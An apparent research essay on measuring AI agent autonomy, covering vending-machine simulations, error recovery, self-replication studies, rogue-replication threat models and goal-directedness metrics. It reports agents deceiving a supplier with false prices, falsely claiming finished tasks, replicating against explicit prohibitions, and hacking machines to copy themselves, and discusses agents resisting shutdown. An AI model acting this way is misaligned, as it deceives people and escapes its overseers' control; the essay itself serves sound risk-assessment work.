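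Because o1 completed more of the tasks, its remaining failures came from harder ones, where any agent may be more likely to give up. The larger share of abandoned tasks therefore doesn't establish that o1 gave up more readily. The fall in repetition is more convincing, since harder tasks would, if anything, give an agent more chances to get stuck. Kwa and colleagues list being better at adapting to mistakes among the main causes of longer horizons. Still, in half of o1's failures a more persistent agent might have carried on, so o1 had improved at avoiding repetition but was still weak at persisting.

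### Running a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the individual steps are easy and the difficulty comes from keeping going. Each agent started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent looked up wholesalers, ordered stock by email and set prices. Another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a sub-agent stood in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but ended early if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

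Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average over five runs, $2,218, ahead of o3-mini's $907. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, made $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no items sold. Every model had runs that collapsed, which can be hard to see from the average score. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within days without a sale, but its average was still $572, a modest profit.

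The collapses usually started from the same small mistake. The agent tried to restock on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, when the goods might not arrive until later that day. The sub-agent then reported that the items were missing. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, then found that it was still being charged the $2 fee and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. After a similar misunderstanding, o3-mini began writing its commands as ordinary text, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation stopped.

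In these runs, a single misread date ruined everything that followed, which is far from the model in which an error spoils one step in a hundred. The error was also trivial to repair, so what the agents did next explains much more of the outcome than how often they made mistakes.

One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover. At message 245 it stated that its business had failed, and it did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. At message 1,081 it connected its failed attempt to restock with the date on a delivery email it had opened before. It then had the sub-agent fill the machine and made some sales.

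There is some evidence, though thin, that forgetting was not the whole explanation for why the agents' sales stopped. Each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, plus any notes it had saved. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's sales stopped with the day its memory filled up. Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory was full, and Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across nine models the correlation was only 0.17, based on averages of five runs per model. Giving GPT-4o mini a larger memory made its results worse.

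The second version of the test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, makes it harder to succeed without recovering from setbacks. The agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year while deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, other suppliers try to cheat it and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a post from late September, GPT-6 Astra has the highest average balance, $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. According to Andon Labs, the leading models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse.

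An agent could hardly do this if one late delivery still ended its business, so the best agents have probably become much better at recovering from disturbances in this simulation. Better models may not explain all of the improvement, because Andon Labs also gave the agents better tools for notes and reminders and made the scoring clearer. The clearer scoring could matter because Sonnet's collapse in the first version involved mistakenly treating ten days without sales as the condition for failure.

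However, the bank balance is a poor measure of recovery. *Vending-Bench 2*, Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's result. An agent that never falters but overpays for its drinks will remain far below that figure. Andon Labs names finding good prices as the other trait that leading models share.

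Training for business skill may also affect the score. Petersson reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7, which made his team suspect a fault in the benchmark. He then found that Anthropic had described removing a part of the newer model's training meant to develop business skills. He attributes the drop to this change, which is plausible, but nobody has isolated the effect. It would be strange to call Opus 4.8 less autonomous because it had become worse at bargaining.

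A model can also earn less because it suspects it is being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2. In that account, the model recalled details from the paper on the original benchmark, and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for a test question. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and finished twelfth.

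The balance also doesn't show how an agent earned its money. In its September post, Andon Labs describes Claude Opus 5.5 giving a new supplier a false list of its previous supplier's prices, each about 20% below what the agent had paid. A test of whether agents can complete a year of work can now also be used to detect cheating, but only because somebody reads the transcripts.

*AutoVend* (2026) lists several later business simulations, which cover single online shops, a supermarket and a group of stores that share a warehouse. It argues that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Some of the newer simulations therefore track progress during the run or attribute gains and losses to particular actions.

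### Scoring recovery apart from success

A success rate alone does not show whether an agent rarely makes mistakes or makes more and repairs them. For example, a careful agent might perform 99.9% of its steps correctly and never repair an error, while a resilient agent performs 99% correctly and repairs nine errors in ten. Under the independence assumption, both finish a 100-step job about 90% of the time. If something outside their control goes wrong on a further 1% of steps, the careful agent's success rate falls to about 33%, while the resilient agent's falls to about 82%, provided it can repair these new problems equally well.

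The careful agent can fairly be called autonomous, but only while its surroundings stay as orderly as they were in the test. A factory robot that never drops a part can work without human help even if it doesn't know how to pick one up. Once the agent's surroundings change, a person has to fix what goes wrong, so the agent was relying partly on whoever kept those surroundings orderly. This is a serious limitation for risk assessment, because someone who misuses a stolen model may have to deal with closed accounts, blocked servers and defenders who change the passwords. An agent that works only when nothing goes wrong would be of limited use to them.

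Considering ordinary commercial use, Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system, because a person checks an assistant's output. They recommend that reliability requirements rise with the degree of autonomy. They treat reliability as a condition for granting autonomy, whereas in the stolen-model case, recovering from errors is part of the dangerous ability. A developer might therefore welcome better error recovery in a product and also see it as a reason for stronger safeguards.

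Their study also offers one way to score recovery separately. They first ran each agent normally on GAIA, which has 165 tasks involving web browsing and files, and on a checked set of 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They then ran the agents again while making tools time out, refuse a login or return an error 20% of the time. Fault robustness is the success rate with faults divided by the success rate without them, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 20% to 18%. Dividing by the normal success rate removes most of the influence of general ability.

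Most of the 15 models scored near the maximum on recovery from technical faults. The same study found only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months of releases, and large differences in how well models coped with a reworded instruction. Recovery therefore seems to be a relative strength. But the measure has become so easy that it can no longer separate good agents from better ones, and the faults it uses are easy to handle. A time-out, for example, produces an error message, so the agent doesn't have to discover that anything is wrong, and trying again is often enough.

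The Stockholm café is a harder case. When Andon Labs asked the agent running it, which used GPT-5.5, to justify the opening hours, the agent examined past sales and concluded that the existing hours were best because there were no sales outside them. But the café had never been open at any other time. No tool had failed and no error message appeared, so an agent with perfect fault robustness could still keep making this mistake for years.

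Testers need the whole record of a run to catch such errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists recoverability as a separate property to evaluate in systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, and recommends measuring the entire course of a task as well as its result. A tester could read the records, mark each error and calculate the share that the agent repaired. This is laborious, and it has the same flaw as the comparison between GPT-4 and o1. A better agent avoids the easy errors, so the errors it makes are harder to repair, and its repair rate may be no higher than a weaker agent's.

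Starting every agent from the same error would remove that flaw, and a method Petersson describes could be adapted to do this. His team copies a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's accumulated history, and continues the copy in simulation as many times as they like. They used it to replay a radio listener's request for a song associated with Nazi marches, 25 times for each model. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. That experiment tested judgement, but a tester could also copy a vending business on the morning when the restocking fails, give the copy to each agent, and count the runs in which the agent resumes selling drinks.

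The result would depend on which errors the tester chose, and an agent might have to recover from a mistake, such as misreading the delivery date, that it would never have made itself. Testers would also have to decide which obstacles an agent ought to overcome. An agent that finds another route after a time-out has recovered, but one that does so after being denied access may be getting round a restriction that someone put there on purpose. Simply counting resumed runs would give the agent credit for both.

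## Autonomy as obtaining resources and staying in operation

An agent that operates a simulated vending machine for a year and recovers from every setback can still depend on people to keep it running. In Andon Labs' simulation, the company pays for the model and the computer, and the agent stops when the company ends the program. A self-sufficient agent would keep running without such a sponsor.

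Researchers usually define self-sufficiency in AI agents through autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), a term that Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced. In their definition, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help:

- earn an income, whether honestly (by freelancing, say) or through crime
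- turn that income, or whatever else it has, into extra computing power
- set itself up on new machines, weights and scaffold included, and become better at what it does
- notice that a plan isn't working and switch to a different one

The last ability is recovering from problems that could stop the agent from running. For example, an agent that loses its account with one cloud company has to detect the loss and find another.

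Kinniment and colleagues left escaping from the developer off the list because someone may steal or leak a model's weights, in which case the system would not need to escape.

The list includes copying, although a single agent that paid its own server bill would already be self-sufficient in the everyday sense. Copies make a system harder to stop, because shutting it down requires finding every machine it runs on. They also make it harder to assess. A tester sees what one agent does in a few hours, but an assessor would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over several years while spending their income on faster hardware and further training.

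### Four agents and twelve tasks

Kinniment and colleagues, most of them at the organisation now called METR, built three agents on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. They gave each agent 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to retraining a language model to handle longer texts. A person monitored the runs, played the part of outsiders where necessary and rewrote refusals. For example, the overseer would replace "I cannot complete this task" with a promise from the agent to make a plan. The results therefore show what the agents could do, but not whether they would have done it without these overrides.

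Only nine of the 48 runs succeeded, all on four tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing popular BBC articles and looking up an election result on Wikipedia. None of the agents got an existing open model working on a rented server, even though the testers gave them the account.

In one of the hardest tasks, an agent tried to obtain the university password of a student who had agreed to take part. It researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing login page and got stuck while signing up for web hosting. Another agent had to make sure its own scaffold always restarted after a crash. It issued a command that would have shut the scaffold down if it had been running on that machine.

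Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they thought were easier than ARA, so an agent that fails most of them is very unlikely to be capable of ARA. On this basis they concluded that the four agents were far from ARA. The tasks cannot show that an agent is capable of ARA, because an agent could pass them all and still be incapable of it.

However, they warned that their tests could not rule out ARA in the next generation of models, those trained with about 100 times as much effective computing power, unless developers also ran tests during training. Better scaffolds or further training could also make the existing models more capable. They had already seen a hint that further training could do this, because the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an early version, even though OpenAI's extra training had aimed to make it helpful and harmless.

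### Breaking replication into parts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later built a larger set of tests by asking what an agent would need to do in order to replicate on the internet. AISI's *RepliBench*, from 2025, divides the ability into four parts:

- obtaining weights, which means copying the model out of the place where its owner keeps it
- replicating onto computing hardware, which means starting working copies on new machines
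- obtaining resources, such as money or computing power
- persistence, which means keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods

Kinniment and colleagues had left out the first part. Its difficulty depends almost entirely on the model. Weights that a company guards may be very hard to copy, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an agent built on one does not need to steal them.

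AISI tested seven models on 20 families of tasks. The best model's pass@10 score, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, was above 50% on 15 families, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest versions. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@10 equals 1 − (1 − p)^10, which reaches 50% when p is about 6.7%. A model can therefore score above 50% on a task that it fails about 14 times out of 15.

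Whether that is good enough depends on the consequences of failing. An agent can retry a cryptocurrency payment until it goes through, but it may get only one chance to copy guarded weights before someone notices. Partly for this reason, METR's 2024 protocol used average success, and its results would look worse than AISI's for the same model.

The models did best where they had a clear interface, such as a cloud computing provider's website. They were weaker at setting up lasting copies of an agent from scratch and at getting model weights out past realistic defences. All of them failed a simulated bank-style identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of a fabricated identity card. AISI expected this to change soon, because better image generators had come out after the tests.

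Some failures may not reflect inability. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not begun, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip steps that seemed ethically dubious. Kinniment and colleagues could overwrite an open refusal, but testers have to read the record closely to notice a quietly skipped step.

Scores have since risen. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 AISI report in which measured replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI ran RepliBench in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible, and scored each task separately, so the 60% is not the probability that a model could replicate on the internet. AISI listed end-to-end tests against realistic security as future work.

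### Claims that models already copy themselves

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested much weaker models and reached a much more alarming conclusion. Their paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reported that 11 of 32 systems could already replicate themselves. Two of them, built on Qwen2.5-32B and a large Mistral model, did so in seven out of ten trials. The smallest successful models had around 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

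Pan and colleagues define self-replication as creating a separate, running copy with the same functions on a device the system can access. That last condition explains most of the disagreement. Their instructions to the agent included an address where it could request a new machine and the login details it needed. The model's weights were in a folder on the agent's own machine, along with scripts for starting the model. The agent had to log in, move nearly all its components to the new machine, install missing software and start the copy. A trial succeeded if the copy then answered a greeting.

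This is a real achievement for an agent with no step-by-step guide. Pan and colleagues had deliberately left some necessary software off the list in the agent's files, so the agent had to work out what was missing. In a separate trial, the new machine had too little disk space, so the agent deleted existing files to make room. But Pan and colleagues' first milestone, "resource acquisition", is using a password that the testers had supplied, whereas for Kinniment and colleagues, acquiring resources meant earning the money for the machine.

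Pan and colleagues acknowledge this, arguing that acquiring resources and replicating are independent abilities and that people increasingly give agents access to other machines anyway. The group's earlier paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), also set aside scenarios in which the system must first acquire resources. The argument is a reasonable basis for choosing what to study, but it does not support the claim that these systems have crossed a "red line" if the line exists because nobody could shut down a system that crossed it. If an agent can copy itself only onto machines its owner provides, the owner can stop it by turning those machines off.

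Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory gave agents even more help with replication. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, they put agents in charge of an online service on a computing cluster and told them to keep its response time low. When demand rose, the agent could add copies of its own service with a standard command, and the cluster did the copying. Nobody told the agent to replicate, but a human administrator would also solve the problem by adding copies.

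Zhang and colleagues also counted the trials in which an agent made more copies than the task required, to separate the ability to replicate from the tendency to overdo it. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B had the same success rate, replicating in all ten trials, but Claude never exceeded the requirement and made 20 copies in total, while Qwen exceeded it every time and made 66.

The number of excess copies is still an odd measure of danger, since an administrator who starts six servers when two would do has wasted money but hasn't lost control of anything. Obedience might matter more, and it ranks the models differently. Claude Sonnet 4 had a perfect record on excess copies but was one of the models least responsive to instructions that also forbade using the cluster's resources. It went on replicating in every trial under those instructions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stopped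 completely.

The meaning of "copy" also changed between the definition and the test. Zhang and colleagues define self-replication as deploying a complete replica, including the model's weights. But Claude's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, so Claude can't have copied them. It copied the program that calls the model, and those copies would all stop working if Anthropic closed the account. The replications behind Claude's 100% score therefore don't meet the study's own definition.

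In February 2026 the same laboratory published a harder version in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers again told agents to keep a service running, but an automatic process kept shutting copies down to free up resources. The process also removed any copies the agent added to the original service, so to succeed the agent had to set up a separate service that the process did not affect.

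Most of the 21 model variants launched a copy at least once, but 14 never completed the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, completing it in 70% of trials. Qwen2.5-72B launched copies in 80% of trials but never completed the task, because it kept enlarging the service that was under attack. Qwen2.5-32B, which had replicated in 70% of Pan and colleagues' trials, launched a copy in only 10% here and also never finished. Whether these models "can self-replicate" depends on whether the tester requires a copy only to start or also to last.

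### Replication onto hacked machines

The tests in Shanghai provided a place for the agents to copy themselves to. Air and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, instead required agents to break into a computer. They gave each agent the name of a target computer and told it to take control of the machine, install a model and scaffold there and get the copy working. The target ran a web application with one deliberate weakness, which the agent had to find for itself.

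Open-weight models copied their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre processor, produced a working copy in 33% of trials, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B in 19%. Models available only through their developers' servers could not copy their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. On that version of the task, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of trials, up from 6% for Opus 4 nine months earlier, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%, up from 0% for GPT-5.

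The Claude and GPT figures show skill at installing a model on a hacked machine, which is only part of self-replication. Opus 4.6 leaves behind a Qwen agent, and any further spread depends on what that agent can do. The 81% figure is therefore weak evidence of how far replication would spread.

All these percentages also leave out refusals, which were common. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 trials and produced a working copy in only 15% of all trials. Leaving refusals out is right for measuring capability, especially for open-weight models, since a malicious user can train the refusals away. The 15% figure is the better measure of what GPT-5.4 tends to do when asked.

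Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, with each new copy carrying out the next attack. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. This was a single run, but in repeated trials with a different model, Qwen3.5-122B, copies produced a further copy in only 9% of trials at the second step and 6% at the third.

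The targets had no firewall, monitoring or other defences, and they stored login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them. Every target also had the expensive processors that the model needed. Air and colleagues suggest that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that have such processors, are reachable from the internet and are weak enough to break into. They did not test that step.

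The table compares what four of these tests required of the agent with what the testers supplied.

| Step | AISI | Pan and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Air and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earning money | Tested separately | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Getting computing power | Tested separately | Supplied on request | Supplied | Taken from a named, weak target |
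| Getting the weights | Tested separately | Supplied | Not needed for closed models | Supplied |
| Starting a working copy | Tested separately | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Staying in operation | Tested separately | One trial | Tested against an automatic process | Not tested |

Pan, Liu, Air and their colleagues all say they study self-replication, but none of their tests required an agent to earn anything. AISI's tests covered every row, though never in one continuous run.

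### From the parts to the whole

AISI concludes from its separate tests that if a model can't do all the tasks, it probably can't replicate autonomously, but that success on all of them would not guarantee that it can.

Air and colleagues' records show why the guarantee fails. They noted how far each trial got:

| Stage reached | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Started the task | 36 | 37 |
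| Took full control of the target | 36 | 37 |
| Found the model's files | 35 | 37 |
| Copied them to the target | 8 | 32 |
| Started the model there | 4 | 26 |
| Got an answer from the copy | 2 | 6 |

Both models would have scored perfectly on a test of hacking alone, but Opus 4 failed most of its trials while copying the files, and Opus 4.5 failed most of its trials at the very end. Someone who tested only the early stages would have greatly overestimated both models. The average over the five later stages is also misleading, because it is about 75% for Opus 4.5, which finished the job in only 16% of trials.

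Separate tests also miss the work of getting from one part to the next. They normally start the agent as if the earlier steps had gone perfectly, whereas in a continuous run it has to work with the results of its own earlier steps. For the open-weight models, Air and colleagues used one agent to take over the target and had it start a second agent to do the copying. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control in 30 trials but started the second agent in only 15 of them. AISI's four parts don't include this handover.

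Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures late in long runs to agents running out of working memory or file transfers taking too long, and say that these were typically not limits of capability. That seems too generous. An agent that can't keep track of a long job lacks something it would need for replication, even if a better scaffold could supply it. The distinction between scaffold and model limits still matters for forecasting, because developers can often fix a scaffold faster than they can train a model.

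AISI's other inference, that an agent that fails one part of replication would fail the whole, holds only if the agent has no way around that part. In 2025 every model failed AISI's identity check, which AISI saw as a serious barrier to using ordinary financial services. Air and colleagues' agents never faced an identity check, because they took computing power without paying for it. An agent might also pay a person to open the account. A failed test is strong evidence that an agent can't replicate only if the tester has thought of the other routes, and a capable agent may find one the tester missed.

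### What a rogue population would need

METR's 2024 analysis, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, examined the danger as a whole. Air and colleagues describe it as treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Its central argument, which Pan and colleagues quote, is that misaligned agents can do only limited harm while people can easily catch them and shut them down, and that replication raises this limit by giving them ways to avoid shutdown.

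On this argument, replication is dangerous mainly because of what else the agents can do. A million copies of a system that can barely browse the web would be a costly nuisance. AISI similarly says that the consequences could range from something like a malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

A population of this kind would need to obtain a model's weights and computing power, make working copies, and keep enough of them running. Getting the weights is easy if the model is open, but may be the hardest step if it is guarded. In that case, a human could steal them for the system.

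Air and colleagues put the rent for a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy of the model would have to earn about $24 to $48 a day to cover its rent. A competent freelance programmer earns far more than that, but can also pass an identity check and open a bank account. AISI found that models had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but that is far from earning a steady income.

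Copies that steal computing power pay no rent, but the owners want their machines back. A population of these copies survives only if each copy starts at least one successor, on average, before someone removes it. At the 33% success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, a copy would need about three attempts, on average, to start one successor. Air and colleagues say each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days before companies detect an intruder. On those figures, a population could grow quickly.

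But the two figures shouldn't be combined. The success rate comes from undefended targets that the testers selected, and each failed attack on a real company risks discovery. An agent that occupies every processor on an expensive machine is also easier to notice than a typical intruder. If real targets cut the success rate to 1%, a copy would need about a hundred attempts, plus the time to find a hundred suitable machines.

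None of these steps looks impossible, and agents have managed simplified versions of several of them. There is least evidence on whether agents can earn money or survive a determined attempt to remove them. The closest thing to an opponent in these tests was Liu and colleagues' automatic process, which never adapted to the agent as a human defender would, for example by looking for the new service and shutting that down too.

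There are also reasons to give replication less weight than its reputation suggests. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that experts consulted about the Palisade results were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about replication. A criminal can supply the money, machines and list of targets, which replication tests tend to leave out, so an agent can be useful for crime long before it is self-sufficient. Air and colleagues note that by 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped using replication ability as a direct trigger for stronger safeguards.

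METR has treated replication as part of a wider subject. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes a programme that combines research on autonomous capabilities with research on the automation of AI development, and looks for better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control. This broader approach is sensible if replication mostly multiplies the effect of other abilities. A system that could do advanced AI research might be dangerous inside a single company's data centre, even if it never copied itself.

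### A computer worm

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. It takes computing power from the machines it infects and keeps running for as long as it can find unprotected ones. A successful worm would outperform every agent in these studies at spreading and persisting, but it can't write a business letter or fix a bug in someone's code.

The worm is therefore quite self-sufficient but can complete almost no tasks end to end. A test that counts only copies would rate it as highly autonomous, which is reasonable as long as nobody reads the result as a measure of general ability. To interpret a replication score, risk assessors also need to know what each copy can do once it arrives.

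The requirement to earn money doesn't reliably exclude worms from ARA, since criminals have written malicious programs that make money. The requirement to adapt excludes them more effectively. A simple worm has a fixed method of attack, so it stops spreading once enough computer owners have fixed the weakness it exploits. A system capable of ARA would detect that its method no longer worked and look for another.

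Some developers have tested whether a model can write a worm, and Pan and colleagues rightly distinguish this from a model that copies itself. The worm in those tests is a script. It may call a language model over the internet, but it loses access when the provider closes the account. A copied open-weight model keeps its abilities and doesn't depend on such a provider.

Palisade's chain of four machines falls between a simple worm and ARA. The agent found a way into every target even though each had a different weakness and the instruction contained no ready-made attack, which a simple worm could not have done. But the weaknesses were all common types and easy to exploit, and the agent never had to give up on a target and choose another.

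Testers could look for adaptation directly by disabling a method that has been working. Liu and colleagues came close to this with their automatic process. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually reached a separate service. Qwen2.5-72B behaved much more like the worm, adding copies to the same shrinking service until the trial ended.

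## Autonomy as pursuing goals of its own

A computer worm spreads because somebody wrote it to spread, and an agent that keeps adding copies of a service may do so only because somebody told it to keep the service running. Neither shows self-direction, the pursuit of goals that no person gave the system. Fears of losing control over AI often centre on this sense of autonomy, but people who say that an agent "has its own goals" can mean any of three things:

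- *Steady pursuit:* the agent keeps working toward the goal someone gave it, despite obstacles and distractions.
- *Unrequested subgoals:* the agent takes up intermediate aims that nobody asked for, because they help it reach the goal someone gave it.
- *Final goals of its own:* the agent pursues, for its own sake, something that nobody gave it as a goal.

In Andon Labs' vending machine simulation, an agent that is still trying to make money after a year shows steady pursuit of its goal. Claude Opus 5.5 served the business by giving a supplier false prices. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, so the deception was an unrequested subgoal. The model would have shown a final goal of its own if it had spent the profits on something unrelated to the business and found new ways to do so whenever the simulation stopped it.

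Every agent needs subgoals that nobody requested, and most of them are harmless. For example, a programmer who asks for a bug fix doesn't mention opening the log file, but the agent has to open it. Risk assessors care about the subgoals that the user would have forbidden, so they need to know what the user authorised as well as what the agent did.

### What full autonomy would require

In philosophy, autonomy usually means choosing one's own goals. By that standard, an agent is autonomous only if it has final goals of its own, so a coding agent that works alone for a week is unsupervised but not autonomous. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig defends this view in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary from a computer science perspective, explains that Totschnig finds the usual meaning of autonomy in AI weak because it assumes a fixed final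 goal. For him, a fully autonomous agent is one that can change its goals.

A common argument holds that a rational agent would never change its final goal. An agent that only wants to win chess games would judge any change to its goal by how many games it would win afterwards, so it would refuse to start preferring draws. If that is right, people who define the final goal correctly at the start have nothing to fear from the system later. The commentary associates this conclusion with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who write about superintelligent AI. Totschnig rejects it because he thinks an intelligent system would have a complex understanding of its goals and could revise them in light of its values. For example, someone who sets out to be a good teacher may discover that good teaching is not what they thought, and end up with a different aim.

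This seems to describe language models better than the chess example does. Language models have no separate component that stores a final goal. Whatever goals they have come from training and from written instructions, which they have to interpret. But the values that guide changes to a language model's goals also come largely from training. An agent that revises its goals using values its developer instilled is not obviously more self-governing than one that keeps its original goal. People similarly get values from their upbringing, so this doesn't refute Totschnig. It does mean that the extent to which an agent's goal is its own is a matter of degree, and that a tester can't establish that no person gave the agent a goal just by observing that the goal has changed.

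Some argue that risk requires much less than this, because even an ordinary assigned goal can give an agent reasons to act dangerously. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a website online. Money, computing power and passwords would help with that, as they would with almost any goal. So would preventing anyone, including the company, from switching off the server. A capable agent could work this out without choosing a goal for itself. The weak point of the argument is the step from having a reason to acting on it. Developers train models to respect limits, and an agent may see that blocking its owner would help and still not do it. The argument alone doesn't establish how often agents act on such reasons, which is a question of propensity.

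Few methods exist for measuring final goals directly. *Bridging Cognitive Architecture and Developmental Measurement for Artificial General Intelligence* defines autonomy as the ability to generate goals and tasks without explicit instruction, but proposes to assess it through self-awareness, explainability, and security and trust, using tests such as whether a model withholds unreliable answers. A model could do well on all of these without generating a goal. An agent that pursued dangerous goals of its own would score lower on security and trust, and so would appear less autonomous.

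### How well a goal predicts behaviour

A more modest approach is to ask whether assuming a goal helps to predict what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a formula, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a single choice among n options, it is:

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Here s is what the agent observes and d is the option it picks. π_β describes an imaginary chooser that has the hypothetical goal. It picks each option with probability proportional to e^(β × u), where u is how well that option is expected to serve the goal. At β = 0 this chooser picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best option more reliably. E is the average over the agent's actual choices. The formula measures how much better the agent's choices are predicted by the best-fitting version of this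 chooser than by random guessing. For several decisions, the formula sums their terms.

Suppose an agent buys stock every day from one of two suppliers. Which supplier is cheaper changes from day to day, but the price gap is always the same. If the agent always picks the cheaper supplier, the goal "pay less" predicts its choices perfectly and the score is 1 bit per choice (using base-2 logarithms). The score is 0.53 bits if it picks the cheaper one 90% of the time, and zero if it chooses by tossing a coin.

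MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score doesn't change when someone rescales the goal, for example from dollars to cents, and that it is zero for anything the agent can't influence. Any behaviour perfectly serves the goal of behaving in exactly that way, so a stone could count as pursuing the goal of lying still. Their measure can avoid this problem by defining goals only in terms of the state of the world, not the agent's own actions. They tested it only in small experiments, far simpler than the work of a modern coding agent.

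MEG is most relevant to steady pursuit, since a high score means that some goal explains the behaviour well. The score doesn't show where the goal came from. A tester could compare the assigned goal with other candidates, and a better score for an unassigned goal would be a warning. But an agent that collects money only to pay its suppliers will also score well on "collect money". To distinguish a subgoal from a final goal, the tester would have to change the situation so that money no longer helped, and see whether the agent kept collecting it.

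Even that test assumes that behaviour reveals the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with misaligned objectives may behave helpfully because that is useful to it, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of aligned objectives as systems become more capable. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes the more basic objection that goals depend on who is attributing them. MEG is open to this objection because someone has to choose the candidate goals, but anyone can then check which of them best predicts the system's behaviour.

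### How fully a model uses its abilities

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, start from a goal that the tester assigns, and ask how much of its ability a model uses to reach it. In simplified notation, their measure is:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_able is the best result available to an agent with that model's abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

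R_able is the difficult part to estimate, because a poor result could mean either that the model lacked an ability or that it didn't use it. Everitt and colleagues therefore tested the necessary abilities separately. In their simulated world of blocks, for example, building the tallest possible tower requires the model to measure blocks, choose among them and carry out the plan. Results on these subtasks show what the model should achieve if it combines its abilities fully. If random building gives a tower of 20 centimetres, a strong model that could reach 30 but stops at 27 scores 0.7, while a weaker model that reaches its limit of 25 scores 1.

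The evaluation used four main tasks to test models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most models were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness score was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its task performance, so the score seems to measure something besides ability. Prompts meant to motivate the models had only a moderate effect.

This measure covers only how steadily an agent pursues a goal, since the tester supplies the goal and the formula doesn't detect forbidden subgoals. A perfect score isn't necessarily desirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness, because the end doesn't justify every means. For example, an agent might score very well if it measured each block twice, even if it then stole a taller one from its neighbour.

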